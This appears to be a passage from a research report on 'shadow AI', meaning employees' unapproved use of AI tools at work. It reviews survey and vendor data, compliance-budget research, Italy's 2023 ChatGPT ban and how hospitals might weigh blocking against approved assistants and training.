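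Of the office workers who had ever used AI for work, 66% had used tools that they believed company policy didn't allow, though some may have been wrong about the policy. Many employers knew about this use, although Udinmwen's headline calls it secret. Of the people who broke the rules, 53% had received informal feedback about doing so and 48% had faced formal consequences.

Half of the respondents had used personal devices to do work tasks with AI, and 44% had used AI to work around the limits of approved tools. Neither figure measures how many people were evading a refusal, because a company may allow personal devices and the limit may just be a missing feature. Among respondents, 34% had entered customer data into public AI tools and 31% had entered confidential documents or strategies. These are the closest figures to a count of forbidden inputs, but they don't show how many people were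 breaking a rule.

A much larger survey found a lower rate of rule-breaking. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide, which the University of Melbourne ran with the consulting firm KPMG. In it, 58% of employees regularly used AI for work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Employees may hide AI use without breaking a rule, for example because they want credit for the work.

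In medicine, much unapproved use involves no ban. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 British family doctors, recruited through the website Doctors.net.uk. A quarter used generative AI in their clinical work, but only 3% said their employer had prohibited it. Even if every doctor under a ban used AI anyway, they would make up only about an eighth of the users. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026), a study of physicians' written answers about unauthorised tools, counts clinical use of ChatGPT as unauthorised because ChatGPT has not passed the EU's assessment for medical devices. A doctor can therefore be counted as an unauthorised user without ever having met a refusal.

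Interviews give a better idea of what people do under a real ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) studied blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked at companies that prohibited generative AI. Some of the eight used it secretly. One participant said they tried not to use AI but couldn't keep pressing buttons to find a chat message while a meeting waited for them. Another, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had knowingly ignored other people's use. A ban that delays most employees by a few minutes may hinder a disabled colleague much more, so an institution should have a quick way to grant exceptions.

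### Why recorded violations rise

Network data don't depend on what people remember or admit, but news reports can misdescribe them. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reported a 93% rise in the sensitive data that employees uploaded to AI tools. The figure comes from the security company Zscaler (2026), which described it as the growth in all data that its customers sent to AI applications. The 2025 total, 18,033 terabytes from about 9,000 organisations, includes harmless text. Most of the increase reflects more use of AI, because AI transactions rose by 83% in the same period and data per transaction rose by only about 5%.

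Palmer also reports 410 million data loss prevention violations involving ChatGPT, up 99%. This is closer to a count of forbidden inputs, because each violation is a match with an organisation's rule. But the number also rises when an organisation adds rules, monitors more computers or gets more false alarms. Suppose a hospital's staff send 200 forbidden messages a day, spread evenly across its computers, and its software has 90% recall but covers only half of them. The software records 90 violations a day. Once it covers every computer, it records 180, even though the staff behave as before.

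A check that works well can even raise the number of logged violations. If it blocks a letter and then blocks three more versions from the nurse, the log may contain four violations although no data left the hospital. Zscaler's customers blocked 39% of AI transactions, according to the company's *ThreatLabz AI Security Report 2026* (2026).

Netskope, the source of the figure of 223 monthly incidents in the first section, recorded twice as many violations in the average organisation as a year earlier, while the number of people using AI applications tripled and the number of prompts rose sixfold. Violations therefore fell by about a third per user and about two thirds per prompt. Netskope attributes the slower growth in violations to poor monitoring, since half of organisations have no enforceable data policy for AI. That is a good reason to think the true number of violations is higher, but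 if the same share went undetected in both years, the growth rate would be unchanged. Another possible explanation is that much of the new use is routine.

Zscaler and Netskope both sell software that inspects and blocks such traffic. PagerDuty's technology chief urges executives in its press release to direct employees' enthusiasm for AI into "proven platforms", shortly after describing PagerDuty's own AI products. The companies benefit when readers mistake growth in AI use for growth in leaks, though that doesn't make their counts wrong.

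### The compliance budget and shadow security

Research on workplace security from before chatbots helps explain why people who accept a rule may still break it. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended largely on the burdens and benefits they experienced or expected. They put up with the effort up to a limit, then stopped complying. Beautement and colleagues call this limited tolerance a compliance budget and advise employers to use it for the rules that matter most.

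As an invented example, suppose the nurse will tolerate 30 minutes of extra work a week for security, and logins and passwords already take 15. One mistaken refusal that takes 20 minutes, as in the earlier example about thresholds, would exceed the 15 minutes left. A mask that takes one minute to check could appear 15 times without doing so. Real budgets differ between people, and nobody can measure them with a clock. But the example shows why false alarms can lead people to break rules unrelated to AI, since all the rules draw on the same budget.

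People who follow a rule against using AI give up the time it would have saved them. They probably lose more time as assistants improve, even if the rule stays the same. Staff who tolerated a ban when chatbots could only tidy up a paragraph may find it much harder to accept when an assistant can finish an afternoon's paperwork.

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company to see how people respond to security restrictions. All of them understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 53 said that security measures had blocked their main work, and 43 had resorted to unofficial practices in response. Thirteen described colleagues using other people's accounts because new access took too long to arrange. One new team member got access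 about four months after joining, when he was about to leave.

Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the measures employees invent when they care about security but think they can't follow the official rules. One employee had no encrypted memory stick, so they copied files with an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. A nurse who removes a patient's name before pasting a letter into a personal account is similarly trying to protect the patient, but the rest of the letter may still identify them.

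The participants volunteered after an invitation in the company's newsletter, so a hospital can't use the counts to estimate what share of its staff would behave this way. However, the same explanation appears in *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, which identifies conflict with productive work as the main reason for breaking security rules.

### Whether blocking drives users to worse tools

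Security vendors often argue that bans don't work. In Goldman's article, Brooke Johnson of the software company Ivanti calls the instinct to ban tools misguided because employees learn to hide their use. She cites a finding that nearly a third of people who use generative AI at work hide it completely from management. That figure doesn't show that bans caused the hiding, or that people would have used a safer tool without a ban.

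To test the claim, a hospital could introduce a block on half its wards, chosen at random, and measure AI use on all the wards before and after. It would need an anonymous survey as well as its logs, because it can't monitor personal phones. Suppose the share of staff who use personal accounts for work rises from 30% to 38% on the blocked wards and from 30% to 35% on the others. The block then accounts for about three points of the eight-point rise on the blocked wards. The hospital should also count forbidden inputs, since a nurse may use a personal account only for harmless questions.

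Nobody seems to have published such a study of a workplace. The closest research is on Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an organisation on their profile, the chance that an Italian user published new software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear change in the users' total activity, and no effect on users who listed no organisation.

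Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. They found that searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, and use of the anonymity network Tor both rose in Italy after the ban. They suggest that programmers lost time finding a way around the ban and then went back to work as before. This is plausible, but their data can't show that the people who got around the ban were the same programmers who went back to work as before.

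Later studies of the ban agree that it disrupted work but differ on how much. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian users' productivity fell 8.7% in the first week. It also finds that searches for virtual private networks returned to their earlier level once the ban ended. If many people kept using ChatGPT during the ban, the estimate understates the effect of losing access. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covers over 36,000 developers and finds that the effects depended on experience.

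The Italian evidence supports the idea that people quickly look for ways around a block. It doesn't show that they move to worse tools, because they were trying to reach ChatGPT itself. A national ban also differs from a hospital's rule, since a nurse who breaks the rule risks discipline and may have an approved assistant to use instead.

Netskope argues that blocking works. Nine in ten organisations block at least some AI applications. The number of applications Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the average number in use at an organisation rose only from six to eight. Among the 1% of organisations with the most applications, where Netskope says controls are laxer, the number rose from 47 to 89. But this comparison selects organisations by how many applications they use, which is the outcome that blocking is supposed to affect. Netskope's figures also can't show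 what a blocked employee did next on a phone.

A block can reduce harm even if some users move. Let *d* be the share of refused messages that users take to another tool because of the refusal, and *r* the harm of a disclosure there relative to the harm that the refusal prevents. The refusal reduces total harm when

*d* × *r* < 1.

Suppose a disclosure to a personal account does four times as much harm as the one that a refusal prevents in the hospital's contracted assistant (*r* = 4). The refusal then does more harm than good if users move more than a quarter of the refused messages to personal accounts. If the contracted provider has already received the letter, the refusal prevents only further use of it, so *r* is higher and the refusal does net harm even if users move a smaller share. If the hospital instead blocks one public chatbot and staff switch to another with similar terms, *r*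 is about 1, and the block still helps unless everyone switches. Displacement is therefore a stronger reason to avoid needless refusals in an approved assistant than to leave public chatbots open.

Some users presumably switch to another AI tool after a refusal, but there is no good evidence on whether enough of them do to leave an institution worse off. A hospital could learn a little without an experiment by comparing users whose messages scored just above the refusal threshold with users whose messages scored just below it. The two groups should be similar apart from the refusal. If the refused group uses the approved assistant much less over the following weeks, its members have either stopped using AI or switched to another tool, and an anonymous survey could help show which.

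### Approved tools, training and coaching

The best evidence for approved alternatives is a shift in the accounts people use. The first three rows below are Netskope's figures for people who use AI applications at work, and the last row is derived from them.

| | A year earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Use a personal account | 78% | 47% |
| Use an account the organisation manages | 25% | 62% |
| Use both | 4% | 9% |
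| Share of managed-account users who also use a personal one | 16% | 15% |

Netskope thinks more people are using both managed and personal accounts because managed accounts lack features or convenience. But far more people now have managed accounts, and the share who also use a personal one has barely changed. About six in seven apparently use only the managed account, at least where Netskope can monitor them. This is encouraging, but the figures can't separate the effect of providing managed accounts from the effect of blocking personal ones, which organisations may have done when they bought licences. Eindhoven, for example, banned public AI sites and kept Copilot.

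Other figures suggest that buying a licence is not enough. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80% of American office workers use AI in their jobs but only 22% rely entirely on tools from their employers. IBM sponsored the survey and sells AI products to companies. The figures don't show how many of the others had access to an employer's tool.

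In *Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work*, Paterson (2026), who runs Harmonic Security, a company that sells monitoring, analyses nearly two million minutes of AI use. Workers mostly brought the same tasks to whichever tool was open, and 64% of the time they spent on personal tools at work was for business. Paterson later writes that 64% of business use takes place on personal accounts, which doesn't follow. If staff spent 10 hours on personal tools and 90 on the employer's, business use of personal tools would make up only 6.4 of the 100 hours.

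If people use whatever is open, the hospital should put its assistant where staff already work, such as inside the patient record system, and approve tools before staff find their own. *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026) recommends this for health systems, together with open decision-making that involves the people affected. The paper is a commentary on the Swedish study and did not test faster approval, but its advice fits the research on compliance budgets, because an approved tool that does the job makes the rule easier to follow.

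The evidence on policies and training is weaker. Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work, when its business versions were only months old. People whose organisations had AI policies used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks and knew more about how it stores and processes data, though knowledge was low overall. People with stronger privacy concerns used it less often and for fewer tasks, especially where there was no policy. A clear rule may therefore reassure employees who worry about privacy, in addition to restraining careless use.

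The survey can't establish that policies caused these differences, because organisations with policies may also employ better-informed people. It also left out anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT. Nirschl and colleagues found no sign that the type of policy affected use. Many professionals, including 95% of the British family doctors, have had no training, so it would be easy to find a comparison group for a trial of whether training reduces forbidden inputs.

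Coaching usually means a message that explains the rule when someone breaks it. Netskope recommends it but gives no results. PagerDuty's survey reports how many people received feedback, but not how many of them then stopped. The best evidence comes from the warning experiments in the previous section, where specific suggestions worked better than a general chance to edit.

Who gives the coaching may also matter. In the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, 57 of the 118 employees said they made sense of security messages by discussing them with their manager or colleagues, but the three managers who took part had received no security training. A hospital could therefore start by training its ward managers, because staff will ask them about the assistant even if they can't answer.

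Kirlappos and colleagues also warn employers not to take a lack of complaints as proof that a security measure works. Eight of their participants felt that their reports of security problems went unnoticed. Each refusal should therefore include a link for reporting a mistake, and someone should reply to the reports. If nurses on one ward keep reporting the same refusal, or admit in an anonymous survey that they use their phones for discharge letters, the hospital knows it needs to approve a tool for that task.
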